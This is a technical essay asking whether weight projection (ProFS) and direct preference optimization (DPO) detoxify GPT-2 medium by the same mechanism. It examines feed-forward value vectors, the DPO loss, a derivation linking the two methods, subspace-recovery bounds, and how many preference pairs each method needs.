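# Do weight projection and direct preference optimization detoxify language models by the same mechanism?

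## The two methods and what "the same mechanism" could mean

Detoxifying a language model means changing it so that it produces insulting, obscene or threatening text less often. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. It learns to do this from huge quantities of web text, some of which is abusive. Two ways to detoxify a model are to train it further and to directly edit its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

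Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs, here a non-toxic text and a toxic one, to raise the probability of the non-toxic text relative to the toxic one. ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces) involves no training. It finds a few directions inside the model along which toxic and non-toxic texts differ most, and deletes those directions from some of the weight matrices. Both methods lower the score that an automatic toxicity detector gives to the output of GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model from 2019 used in most of the early experiments.

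It is harder to tell whether the two methods work by the same mechanism. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) presents ProFS as a denoised version of a single DPO step. But *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO leaves the weights that promote toxic words almost unchanged, so DPO doesn't seem to delete anything.

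Whether the two methods share a mechanism matters in practice. Suppose two models earn the same low toxicity score, but one can no longer add toxic content to its output through certain layers, while the other still can, though the inputs that used to trigger this now rarely do. The score alone would not distinguish them, but if someone later trains both on new data or tampers with a few weights, the toxicity may return in only one.

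### Key vectors, value vectors and the toxicity probe

A transformer, the architecture behind GPT-2 and most later language models, keeps a vector called the residual stream for each token. In GPT-2 medium this vector has 1,024 entries, and 24 layers add to it in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block (multilayer perceptron, MLP), which works on one token's vector at a time. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the vector with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary and turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

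The feed-forward block matters most here, because ProFS edits it and because the studies of DPO look for toxicity in it. Leaving out constant terms, its output is a sum:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Each index i stands for one neuron. The block computes the neuron's activation mᵢ by taking the dot product of the incoming vector x with the neuron's key vector kᵢ and applying a fixed nonlinear function σ. It then multiplies the neuron's value vector vᵢ by mᵢ and adds the product to the residual stream. Keys and values are weights, so they are fixed after training, while the activation depends on the input. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons in each layer, about 98,000 in total. Its σ is GeLU, which returns roughly its input when that input is clearly positive and a small negative number or nearly zero otherwise.

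A neuron can therefore stop contributing toxic content either because its activation falls to nearly zero or because its value vector changes. Much of the disagreement about DPO and ProFS is over which of these happens.

The vocabulary of keys and values goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020). They took 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the training passages that activated each key most. Graduate students found at least one recognizable pattern for every key, such as passages about television shows or sentences ending in the same word. Keys in the lower layers responded mostly to surface features like the last word, while keys in the upper layers responded more often to topics.

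Value vectors can be interpreted through the tokens they promote. If eᵥᵥ is the output vector of token w, then neuron i changes the score of w by mᵢ(eᵥᵥ · vᵢ). The dot product eᵥᵥ · vᵢ does not depend on the input, so one can rank the entire vocabulary by it and inspect the top tokens. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, did this for 120 value vectors of the smallest GPT-2. One of them promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Annotators could assign 37% of the vectors' top tokens to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors.

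That difference is real, but most top tokens fitted no concept. Annotators surely missed some patterns, as Geva and her co-authors point out, but a token list is still only partial evidence of what a vector does. The evidence is weakest in the lower layers. In the 2020 study, a value vector's top token there almost never matched the token that followed the passage its key responded to most. Geva and colleagues suggested that the lower layers may not share a coordinate system with the output. The approach is still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares it with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a model's internal states into features.

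Lee and his co-authors trained a linear classifier, the toxicity probe, to get a "toxic direction" to compare with the value vectors. They used 561,808 online comments from a Jigsaw dataset, each labeled toxic or non-toxic. They ran each comment through GPT-2 medium and averaged the last layer's residual stream over all its tokens. They trained the probe on 90% of these averages, and it classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly. Its weight vector has 1,024 entries, the same number as the residual stream, so it can serve as the toxic direction.

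Lee and colleagues collected 128 toxic vectors, the value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the probe. Vector 770 in layer 19 promotes swear words. Others promote milder words; vector 771 in layer 12, for example, promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". A probe's accuracy alone does not establish that the model uses the direction the probe found, so they also tested whether the direction affects the model's output. When they subtracted a multiple of the probe vector from the last layer's residual stream during generation, mean toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.245, with little damage to the model's prediction of ordinary text.

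### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, wanted a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. That older procedure first fits a separate reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, and then trains the language model to earn high reward without straying far from where it started. Rafailov and his co-authors noticed that the best solution to this second problem already determines the reward, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt:

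r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + constant

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to text y after prompt x, and π_ref is the same quantity for a frozen copy of the original model, the reference. The number β sets how heavily the procedure penalizes distance from the reference. To link rewards to choices, the authors used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one text to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The constant is the same for both texts, so it cancels. What remains is a loss with no reward model in it:

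L = −E log s( β log [π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)] )

The first logarithm in the formula measures how much more probable the preferred text y₊ is under the trained model than under the reference. The second does the same for the rejected text y₋. Their difference, times β, is the margin by which training has separated the pair. The logistic function s maps this margin to a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the model ranks the pair correctly. The negative logarithm of that probability is small when the probability is high, and E averages it over all pairs to give the loss. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, it can fall even when the preferred text becomes less probable, as long as the rejected text's probability falls by a larger factor.

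For each pair, the gradient raises the log-probability of y₊ and lowers that of y₋. It scales both effects by β and by s(−margin), which is large when the model still ranks the pair wrongly. At the start of training, the model equals the reference, so every margin is zero and s(−margin) is one half for every pair. Uppaal's group used a β of 0.1. If training then doubles the probability of a preferred text and halves that of its rejected partner, the margin is 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2), or about 0.14, and s(−margin) drops only to 0.47. With so small a β, a pair keeps influencing the weights for a long time. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the s(−margin) factor could make the model degenerate.

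The DPO loss constrains the probabilities of whole texts, without referring to any neuron, layer or direction. It doesn't specify which weights should change to produce those probabilities, so we can't work out DPO's mechanism from the formula and have to examine the trained model.

### The ProFS edit

ProFS is, in a sense, defined by its mechanism. It handles each layer separately and needs one pass of the preference pairs through the model.

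1. Run every toxic text and its non-toxic partner through the unedited model and record one vector for each at the layer in question. Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, a plain-language account of the method, specify that this is the vector at the last token. With N pairs this gives two matrices of N rows, X_tox and X_non.
2. Subtract one from the other: T⁰ = X_tox − X_non. Whatever the two texts of a pair share, such as their topic, should largely cancel.
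3. Compute the mean μ of the non-toxic vectors and remove its direction from every row: T = T⁰(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²).
4. Take the singular value decomposition T = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions of length one, in order of how much of the remaining difference each accounts for.
5. Keep the first k of them, v₁ to v_k (these are singular vectors, a different thing from the neurons' value vectors), and form the projection matrix P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_kv_kᵀ. Their span is the toxic subspace.
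6. Replace the matrix W that holds the layer's value vectors with (I − P)W.

The last step removes each value vector's component in the toxic subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if a value vector were (3, 4) and the toxic direction lay along the first axis, the edited vector would be (0, 4). Since the block's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, it can no longer have any component in the toxic subspace, however strongly the neurons fire. The edit does not change the key vectors or the attention parts, so attention can still add something along the deleted directions.

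To choose k, the number of directions to remove, Uppaal and colleagues started from a statistical estimate of how many directions stand out from noise, which was mostly 2 or 3 for GPT-2 medium, and refined it by cross-validation. They settled on 2 for GPT-2 medium and 10 for larger models. The tokens that each direction promotes suggest why so few directions are enough. In layer 14, the first two promote swear words and terms like "damn" and "stupid", while the third promotes "disclaimer" and "Opinion" and the fourth "nation" and "globalization". In layer 16, though, the third direction also looks toxic, with sexual terms near the top, and an edit with k = 2 leaves it in.

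The other setting is the range of layers to edit. The paper's main text gives layer 11 as the starting point for GPT-2, but the appendix gives layers 15 to 24. The headline toxicity figure of 26.83%, compared with 48.00% for the unedited model, corresponds to the appendix range. Editing layers 1 to 10 raised toxicity to 74.63%. This fits the finding that lower layers handle surface features of text, and it shows that deleting the largest toxic-minus-non-toxic difference can make a model more toxic when applied to the wrong layers.

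Step 3 looks like a technicality, and the method fails without it. Read through its tokens, the mean vector μ promotes commas, "and", "the" and similar items, the material that holds sentences together. Subtraction would cancel this component only if both texts of a pair contained it in exactly equal amounts, and they do not. According to Uppaal's group, μ in fact coincides numerically with the first singular vector of the uncentered matrix T⁰, so an edit without centering would delete it first. They tried this on GPT-2 medium with 500 pairs:

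| Model | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 48.00 | 29.70 |
| ProFS with centering | 26.83 | 32.50 |
| ProFS without centering | 9.91 | 94.89 |

This model has the lowest toxicity score of the three, but its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, is near 95. At that level, it has more or less stopped producing English. For example, it continued "Bloody Sunday" with a string of code fragments.

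### The shared test bed

Most comparisons between DPO and ProFS use a single dataset, which Lee's group built. They used sentences from Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as prompts. GPT-2 medium generated the non-toxic continuation of each prompt by always choosing the most probable next token. For the toxic continuation, they used PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), a technique that uses a classifier to shift a language model's activations during generation so that the classifier's target label becomes more likely. This produced 24,576 pairs. Uppaal's group notes that some of the continuations labeled toxic are not. In one of their examples, both continuations are harmless remarks about netball associations.

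PPLM used the toxicity probe as its classifier, so the toxic half of the data comes from GPT-2 medium with its internal states pushed toward the probe's direction. Any method that searches for what separates the two halves therefore has a good chance of finding a direction close to the probe's. If DPO and ProFS agree on where toxicity is represented, the way the pairs were generated may explain part of that agreement.

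Both groups tested their methods on 1,199 prompts from the "challenge" portion of RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw very toxic continuations. To score the continuations, Lee's group used Perspective, a free online service from Jigsaw, while Uppaal's group used Detoxify, an open classifier from the company Unitary. Both groups also measured perplexity on Wikitext-2. Even for the unedited model, one paper reports a perplexity of 21.7 and the other 29.70, so figures can be safely compared only within a paper.

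Neither scorer measures toxicity neutrally. According to the model card for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, one of the Detoxify models, a comment containing swear words will probably be scored as toxic regardless of its author's tone or intent. A method that only suppressed swearing would therefore score well. Detoxify was also trained on three Jigsaw datasets, one of which supplied the comments used for the toxicity probe. Jigsaw's idea of toxicity therefore shapes the probe, which in turn shapes the training pairs, and it also shapes the final scores. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of circularity in toxicity research generally, where errors in the standard go unnoticed because the systems being tested share them.

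Another problem with Perspective is that Jigsaw retrained its model without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Scores from 2024 and 2026 may therefore not measure the same thing, and nobody will be able to check after December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets as the last day of service.

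### Four senses of "the same mechanism"

The claim that DPO and ProFS work by the same mechanism could mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the two methods yield the same outputs. A crude test compares toxicity scores and perplexity, and a finer one compares which tokens lose probability and by how much. Even perfect agreement would not show that the methods change the model in the same way internally. A neuron contributes mᵢvᵢ, its activation times its value vector. The toxic part of this product disappears if either the activation goes to zero or the value vector loses its toxic component, and the final probabilities could be the same in both cases.

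"The same mechanism" could also mean that both methods change the weights in the same direction. ProFS changes the weights by exactly −PW, only in the value matrices of the upper layers, and everything it removes lies in the toxic subspace. DPO can change weights anywhere in the network, so the test is how much of its change lies in that subspace compared with what chance would give. This test can be applied to DPO's first gradient step or to the sum of thousands of steps, and Uppaal's single-step claim concerns the first step.

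The two methods can also be compared by the changes they cause inside the model as it generates text. In this sense, they share a mechanism if they lower the same activations and shift the residual stream in the same way. ProFS acts on value vectors and DPO might act mainly through activations, in which case their mechanisms would differ even if their outputs matched. But ProFS may change activations too, since editing layer 15 changes the input to layer 16. An activation that falls after DPO also need not be the cause of the lower toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), the drop in toxic neurons' activations accounts for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction, depending on the model. Establishing a cause requires an intervention, such as copying activations from one model into the other.

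Finally, the methods might count as the same if the resulting models respond alike to later changes, such as further fine-tuning or rescaling some of their weights. This sense matters most to anyone who relies on a detoxified model, and equal scores today are weak evidence of it. If a neuron's toxic value vector is intact but its activation is now close to zero, anything that raises the activation again brings the toxic contribution back. If projection has instead removed the toxic component from the value vector, raising the activation doesn't restore it, and the toxicity would have to return by some other route, through attention or through directions that the edit left in place.

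## The derivation that presents projection as a denoised DPO step

Uppaal and colleagues support their description of ProFS as a denoised DPO step partly with a derivation. They assume a simple statistical model of a layer's vectors and a simple model of next-token prediction, then compute the first DPO gradient. That gradient contains toxic directions mixed with other material. They say ProFS extracts the same directions more cleanly. They call the connection conceptual, and it applies only to the start of training. Even there, the algebra does not fully support the description, because the toxic directions enter the gradient on one side of the weight matrix and ProFS removes them on the other.

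### The factor model

A factor model explains many measured numbers through a few hidden ones. The measured numbers here are the entries of x_tox and x_non, the vectors that a layer produces for the two texts of a pair:

x_tox = a_tox μ + Bf + Ch + u_tox

x_non = a_non μ + Ch + u_non

The vector μ is the mean direction, which carries commas and common words. The k columns of B are the toxic directions, and the k numbers in f give the amount of each in the toxic text. Similarly, the columns of C are the directions for the context, or what the text is about, and h gives the amount of each. The u terms are noise. μ, B and C are the same for all pairs, while f, h and the u terms vary.

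Subtracting one line from the other cancels Ch, and the centering step of ProFS then removes μ. What remains of each pair is B*f plus centered noise, where B* = (I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²)B is the part of the toxic directions perpendicular to μ. Stacking all N pairs gives

T = FB*ᵀ + R

with the amounts f as the rows of F and the noise as the rows of R. If R were zero and the pairs varied enough to cover all k directions, the first k right singular vectors of T would span exactly the columns of B*. The edit would then delete the centered toxic subspace and nothing else.

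The derivation depends mainly on two assumptions. One is that toxic and non-toxic text share the same mean direction. Uppaal and colleagues found direct support for this in GPT-2 medium, where the toxic and non-toxic means, computed from 500 pairs, overlap almost perfectly in every layer.

The assumption that both texts have the same context is harder to accept. One pair in the dataset begins "A television advertisement, featuring". The preferred text continues with Donald Trump Jr. and an interview on a news program, the rejected one with Snoop Dogg. Subtraction leaves this difference in topic in T, and the singular value decomposition (SVD) cannot separate it from toxicity. The third and fourth singular vectors in layer 14, which promote words about disclaimers and nations, seem to come from such topic differences.

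### How well the decomposition recovers the toxic subspace

With noise, the recovery is only approximate. If P_B* is the projection onto the true centered toxic subspace and P the one that ProFS computes, the error satisfies

‖P − P_B*‖ ≤ c‖R‖ / σ_k(FB*ᵀ)

The left side is the sine of the largest angle between the two subspaces, so 0 means perfect recovery and 1 means the estimate misses some toxic direction completely. On the right, ‖R‖ is the largest singular value of the noise and σ_k is the strength of the weakest toxic direction in the data. The constant c does not depend on the number of pairs.

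Bounds of this type come from the Davis–Kahan theorem, which concerns the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix, and Wedin's 1972 theorem, its counterpart for singular vectors (*A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, 2014). Wedin's theorem is the relevant one here because T is rectangular, with one row per pair and 1,024 columns in GPT-2 medium. For a signal of known rank, *Community Detection from Aggregated Relational Data* (2026) gives Wedin's bound with a constant of 2.

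Suppose there is one toxic direction, the noise in each entry of T is independent with a standard deviation of 1, and the toxic signal in a typical entry is as large as the noise. For vectors of length D, ‖R‖ is then about √N + √D and the signal's strength is about √(ND), so the bound becomes 2(1/√N + 1/√D). This is 0.15 with 500 pairs, an angle of about 9 degrees, and 0.35 with 50 pairs, about 20 degrees.

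The bound here never falls below 2/√D, or about 0.06, no matter how many pairs are added. This floor comes from Wedin's theorem, which bounds the error in the left and right singular vectors together, as *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) points out. The left singular vectors have an entry for every pair, so they do not become easier to estimate as pairs are added. ProFS needs only the right singular vectors, whose error keeps shrinking in this idealized setting.

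The assumption about signal strength is more worrying. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bf with αBf, where α measures how strongly a layer expresses toxicity. If α is 0.1, the bound for 500 pairs rises from 0.15 to 1.5, which guarantees nothing because a sine can't exceed 1.

Duan and colleagues also tested the decomposition on 500 pairs. They computed the top singular direction in each layer of GPT-2 medium and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model from 2025, and listed the tokens each direction promotes. Swear words dominated the lists for layers 21 and 22 of Qwen3, but the list for layer 12 included "ratified", and the list for layer 27, the last, included "Conference" and "Broadcasting". They conclude that toxic subspaces extracted layer by layer are unreliable, so their own method ranks candidate directions by how many of their top tokens appear on a list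 of bad words and builds a single subspace for the whole model from the highest-ranked directions.

A list of harmless tokens doesn't prove that a direction is unrelated to toxicity. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the other end of the ranking may contain swear words. Still, the result fits the algebra, because SVD finds the largest differences between the two sets of texts, and treating those differences as toxicity requires a further assumption.

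### The gradient of the first DPO step

To bring in DPO, Uppaal and colleagues replace the network with a single matrix W between the layer's vector and the output vectors of the tokens:

π(y|x) = exp(e_y · Wx) / Z(x)

Here e_y is the output vector of token y, x is the vector for the text before that token, and Z(x) is the normalizing term, the sum of the same exponential over the whole vocabulary. For pairs in which each text contributes one token, they obtain this gradient at the first step:

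∇L = −(β/N) Σ (e₊x₊ᵀ − e₋x₋ᵀ)

Each product exᵀ is a matrix. Adding it to W moves the output toward e whenever a new input resembles x. The vector on the left therefore belongs to the output side of W, and the vector on the right to its input side.

Substituting the factor model for x₊ and x₋ produces a term that contains B, along with terms for μ, the context and the noise. Uppaal and colleagues therefore interpret a DPO step as a noisy removal of the toxic directions from W. Estimating B by SVD and projecting it out would be the denoised version of that step. Accepting this interpretation requires four checks on the gradient.

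The error in the constant is the least important of them. The weight s(−margin) is one half at the start of training, so the factor should be β/2. This correction halves the gradient without changing its direction, so doubling the learning rate would compensate for it.

The normalizing terms matter more. In this model, the exact gradient of one log-probability is

∇ log π(y|x) = (e_y − ē(x))xᵀ

where ē(x) is the average of all output vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model gives their tokens. The appendix drops ē(x) on the grounds that the normalizing terms cancel between the two texts. They do cancel if x₊ = x₋. But then the gradient for the pair is just

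−(β/2)(e₊ − e₋)xᵀ

and the difference between toxic and non-toxic vectors, on which the comparison with ProFS depends, has disappeared too.

For example, in one pair from the dataset, the preferred text starts "NY 92 begins as a short film" and the rejected one starts "NY 92 begins as a dumpster fire". If each word is one token, the texts are identical up to "as a" and contribute nothing there. At the next word, the contexts are still the same, so the normalizing terms cancel exactly, and the step favors "short" over "dumpster" after "NY 92 begins as a". Nothing in that context is toxic, so x contains no Bf. From the following word on, only the rejected text's context contains "dumpster", so toxic content can enter x, but the normalizing terms no longer cancel. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) states the same restriction, that the simple formula for the gap in log-probability holds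 exactly only where the two texts first diverge.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) gives the exact DPO gradient for each token's score, which for the observed token is proportional to one minus its probability. If the model already gives a preferred token a probability of 0.9, the factor is 0.1. For a rejected token with a probability of 0.001, it is 0.999. The shortened formula, which omits ē(x), gives both a factor of 1. This difference matters for the shared dataset because the non-toxic texts consist of GPT-2 medium's own most probable tokens, while PPLM steered the toxic texts toward words that would often be less probable under the unsteered model. The exact first step therefore probably acts more on the toxic texts than the shortened formula suggests.

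In a later plain-language account, Uppaal and colleagues write the gradient as proportional to a sum of terms e_y(x₊ − x₋)ᵀ, with the same token vector for both texts. This version does contain the difference that ProFS decomposes, but it describes a position where the same token follows a toxic and a non-toxic context, and the normalizing terms do not cancel there.

The derivation also has a sign error. ProFS uses "+" for toxic text, while the DPO loss uses it for preferred text. The appendix defines y₊ as the toxic output but uses it as the preferred one in the loss, which as written would train a model to be more toxic. Swapping the labels fixes this, and the corrected step contains the term −e_tox(Bf)ᵀ, which lowers the score of a toxic token. The error would reverse a DPO step, but it does not affect the projection because it leaves the set of directions unchanged.

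Finally, the derivation and ProFS remove toxic directions on different sides of W. In −e_tox(Bf)ᵀ, the toxic directions in B are on the right, the input side, so the step makes the model less likely to produce a toxic token when its input is toxic. ProFS multiplies W from the left, giving (I − P)W, which removes toxic directions from the matrix's output whatever the input. To match the derivation, the edit would have to be W(I − P), which removes the toxic part of the input. For example, suppose W swaps two axes and the first is toxic. The output-side edit deletes the mapping from the second axis to the first and keeps the mapping from the first to the second, while the input-side edit does the reverse.

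The input-side version cannot be applied to a real feed-forward block. In GPT-2 medium, the value matrix maps 4,096 activations to a vector of 1,024 entries. The toxic directions also have 1,024 entries, so they match only the matrix's output.

One can rebuild the connection for the value matrix, where a text's contribution to the gradient at one position has the form δmᵀ. Here m is the vector of activations, and δ is the direction in which a change in the block's output would raise the text's log-probability. In the last layer, ignoring normalization, δ is e_y − ē(x), so the output side of the DPO gradient is built from the output vectors of tokens. The toxic singular vectors are called toxic because they have large dot products with the output vectors of swear words, so we should expect some overlap between them and the output side of the gradient.

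That argument is better than the one in the appendix. It depends on the words in the training pairs and does not need the factor model's toxic component in x. But it does not establish how much of the gradient falls in the toxic subspace. That has to be measured, because a direction can promote swear words above all other tokens and still account for only a small share of their output vectors.

### Whether the decomposition removes noise

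Uppaal and colleagues explain the word "denoised" by contrasting SVD, which extracts a low-rank subspace directly, with DPO, which has to average out noise over many samples. SVD gives the best rank-k approximation of T, but T includes the noise, so that approximation need not be the best estimate of B.

If every pair in the data differs by the same toxic vector b, plus noise, the obvious estimate of b is the average of the differences. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls this the difference-in-means vector and notes that researchers use it widely. The average equals b + r̄, where r̄ is the average noise, so its relative error is ‖r̄‖/‖b‖.

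For the top right singular vector, the first-order error is ‖Rᵀu‖/σ₁, where u is the left singular vector of the signal. Rᵀu also appears in the version of Wedin's theorem in *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020). Every pair has the same signal, so each entry of u is 1/√N. Then Rᵀu = √N r̄ and σ₁ = √N‖b‖, so the error is again ‖r̄‖/‖b‖.

To first order, then, SVD removes as much noise as averaging does. Beyond first order it does slightly worse, because the top singular vector is a weighted average of the differences, and SVD has to estimate the weights from the noisy data. The plain average uses equal weights, which are correct here. With 500 pairs, 1,024 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each entry, and a toxic vector of length 2, the standard formulas for large random matrices put the average about 36 degrees from the true direction and the top singular vector about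 41 degrees from it.

SVD works better than averaging when toxicity has several directions. Suppose half the pairs differ by (2, 0) because of profanity and half by (0, 2) because of threats. The average difference is (1, 1). Projecting out that direction turns (2, 0) into (1, −1), which keeps half of its squared length. SVD with k = 2 recovers both axes, so projecting them out removes the differences completely. If half the differences were instead (2, 0) and half (−2, 0), the average would be zero and give no direction, but SVD would still find the axis. SVD ignores the sign of each difference, which also protects ProFS from flipped labels.

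However, this advantage is over a single average vector, whereas the DPO gradient is an average of matrices exᵀ. If swear words go with one toxic direction and threatening words with another, the terms for the two groups have different vectors e on the left and so remain separate in the sum. The gradient can then contain both directions, and one could recover them by applying SVD to the gradient itself. The example therefore overstates what DPO loses by averaging.

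What ProFS does remove, under its assumptions, is the material that both texts share. With the labels corrected and the normalizing terms left out, as in the appendix, a pair's contribution to the DPO step is proportional to

−(a_tox e_tox − a_non e_non)μᵀ − e_tox(Bf)ᵀ + (e_non − e_tox)(Ch)ᵀ + noise

ProFS first removes the context term by subtraction, then removes μ by centering. Both terms remain in the DPO gradient because different token vectors multiply them. The word "denoised" is accurate if it means free of these two terms.

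Removing the context and mean terms counts as denoising only if one has already decided that the aim is to find B. The context term trains the model to prefer the non-toxic token in similar contexts. At the position where two texts diverge, before either has become toxic, the toxic term is zero, so all of the useful update comes from the context and mean terms. Removing them gives a cleaner estimate of B but discards what DPO would learn about when to avoid a toxic word.

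### Deleting a component and adding a displacement

Even with a perfect estimate of the toxic subspace, the two methods would use it differently. ProFS replaces W with W − PW, so the amount it subtracts depends on the existing weights, and there is no step size to choose. Since P² = P, repeating the edit with the same P changes nothing.

A DPO step at shared contexts, with learning rate η, adds

ΔW = (ηβ/2N) Σ (e_non − e_tox)xᵢᵀ

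In the linear model, W does not appear in this expression. Given the same pairs and the same vectors xᵢ, a W that writes strongly along the toxic directions therefore receives the same first update as a W from which a projection has already deleted those directions. ProFS would change only the first matrix.

The edit is equivalent to a gradient step on a different loss from DPO's, ½‖PW‖², where ‖PW‖² is the sum of the squared entries of PW. The gradient of this loss is PW, so one step of size 1 gives exactly W − PW. The loss penalizes everything W writes in the toxic subspace, in either direction and for any input. The DPO loss compares the probabilities of two texts and contains no such penalty.

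Projection and a DPO-like update give different results in a small example. Suppose the first axis is the toxic direction, and a layer outputs (3, 2) for a toxic input and (−1, 2) for another input. Projection sets the first coordinate to zero, so both outputs become (0, 2). A DPO-like update shifts the toxic input's output by −2 along the first axis, to (1, 2), and leaves the other output unchanged, assuming the two inputs are perpendicular.

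| Input | Original output | After projection | After a shift of −2 on the toxic input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | (3, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Other | (−1, 2) | (0, 2) | (−1, 2) |

Suppose a swear word has the output vector (1, 0), so its score is the first coordinate of the output. Projection lowers this score from 3 to 0 for the toxic input but raises it from −1 to 0 for the other input, because it also removes the negative component that had lowered the word's score. The shift leaves some toxicity in the first output and does not change the second.

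Negative components also occur in real models. Duan and colleagues found value vectors in Qwen3 that promote ordinary tokens when their activation is positive and swear words when it is negative. Other vectors promote swear words when their activation is positive and can favor harmless tokens when it is negative. A method that deletes both positive and negative components therefore removes some suppression of toxic words along with their promotion.

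A displacement could reproduce the projection for the toxic input alone, where a shift of −3 also gives (0, 2). To match both rows, the update would have to add −3 to one output and +1 to the other. It is not evident why training on a preference for non-toxic text would produce the +1, since that would make the swear word more likely.

Repeating the step separates DPO from projection further. A second shift of nearly −2 would take the toxic input's output to about (−1, 2), past the point where projection stops. DPO's steps shrink as the margin grows, but with β = 0.1 the weight s(−margin) falls to 0.05 only when the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected text has grown by a factor of e³⁰, or about 10¹³. They shrink because the model ranks the pair correctly with increasing confidence, and the amount of toxic content in W has no direct influence on this.

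Several researchers have described DPO as adding a displacement to a model's internal states. In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) treat this displacement as a steering vector, which is roughly fixed. The linear model only partly supports this idea. The update changes the output for a new input x by a sum of terms (e_non − e_tox)(xᵢ · x), so the size of the displacement depends on how closely x resembles the training contexts, and its direction can vary with the words in the pairs. Jafari and colleagues also note that the direction is fixed for one pair of tokens, but that a common direction for all pairs requires a further approximation.

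### Beyond one step and one matrix

The derivation covers only a single step from the original weights. After that step, the margins differ between pairs, so the pairs no longer count equally, and the model's internal vectors have changed. Even the first update may not follow the gradient, because the adaptive optimizers common in language-model training rescale the gradient separately for each weight.

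The linear model also has no natural end point. If some change to W ranks every pair correctly, making that change larger always lowers the DPO loss, which approaches zero without reaching it. The final weights therefore depend on when training stops. *Robust Preference Optimization Through Reward Model Distillation* describes a similar tendency in practice, where the rewards implied by DPO often grow toward infinity and sometimes even the preferred texts' probabilities go to zero. Uppaal and colleagues ended their DPO runs when the loss on held-out pairs stopped improving, a criterion with no counterpart in projection.

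The direction of change can also vary during training. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) analyzes training step by step and finds that the distribution of the training texts determines whether a response gains or loses probability. It connects this to likelihood displacement, in which preferred texts become less likely during training. A gradient computed only at the start does not capture these changes.

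Newer models also provide evidence against a single fixed displacement, although in a different setup. Jafari and colleagues used the DPO loss to train small changes to the attention matrices of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models for a range of target concepts. They compared the average displacement for each concept with a fixed steering vector for that concept, and found that the level of agreement varied between concepts. Low agreement rules out only that vector, as they note, and another fixed direction might still fit.

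The derivation's most serious limitation is that its linear model has only one matrix, W. In a real network, DPO can also lower a toxic neuron's activation by changing the key vectors, the attention parts or any earlier layer. The linear model has no keys or activations, so the only way to make its output less toxic for a given x is to change W. The derivation therefore assumes that toxicity falls because the weights that write it have changed, but ProFS and DPO may differ on this point.

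## Toxicity reduction and the number of preference pairs needed

If projection is a denoised DPO step, it should need fewer preference pairs than DPO. Uppaal and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 medium by giving both methods the same number of correctly labeled pairs, from 5 to 1,000. They ran each method three times at each size, on different random samples.

| Pairs | DPO toxicity (%) | ProFS toxicity (%) | DPO perplexity | ProFS perplexity |
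|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.00 | 48.00 | 29.70 | 29.70 |
| 5 | 47.85 | 40.68 | 29.71 | 31.19 |
| 50 | 47.38 | 30.64 | 29.75 | 31.37 |
| 100 | 46.12 | 28.62 | 29.69 | 32.37 |
| 500 | 37.61 | 26.83 | 29.78 | 32.50 |
| 1,000 | 37.61 | 26.62 | 29.78 | 32.26 |

With 50 pairs, ProFS achieved about four-fifths of the reduction it achieved with 1,000, while DPO lowered toxicity by less than one percentage point. ProFS gains little from further pairs because its subspace changes little after the first 50. Uppaal's group found that subspaces computed from 50 and 500 pairs overlapped almost completely. With fewer than about 20 pairs, the result depends heavily on which pairs are sampled. At 10 pairs, for example, the average toxicity was 42.57%, higher than at 5, and the standard deviation across runs was 6.8 points.

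ProFS needs more data than the smallest sample sizes suggest, because someone first has to choose how many directions to delete and in which layers. The initial estimate of the number of directions alone used 50 pairs. DPO also needs extra pairs, which are held out for its stopping rule.

ProFS was also faster. With 500 pairs on the same graphics card, it took 16 seconds and DPO took 187, though ProFS used about twice as much system memory.

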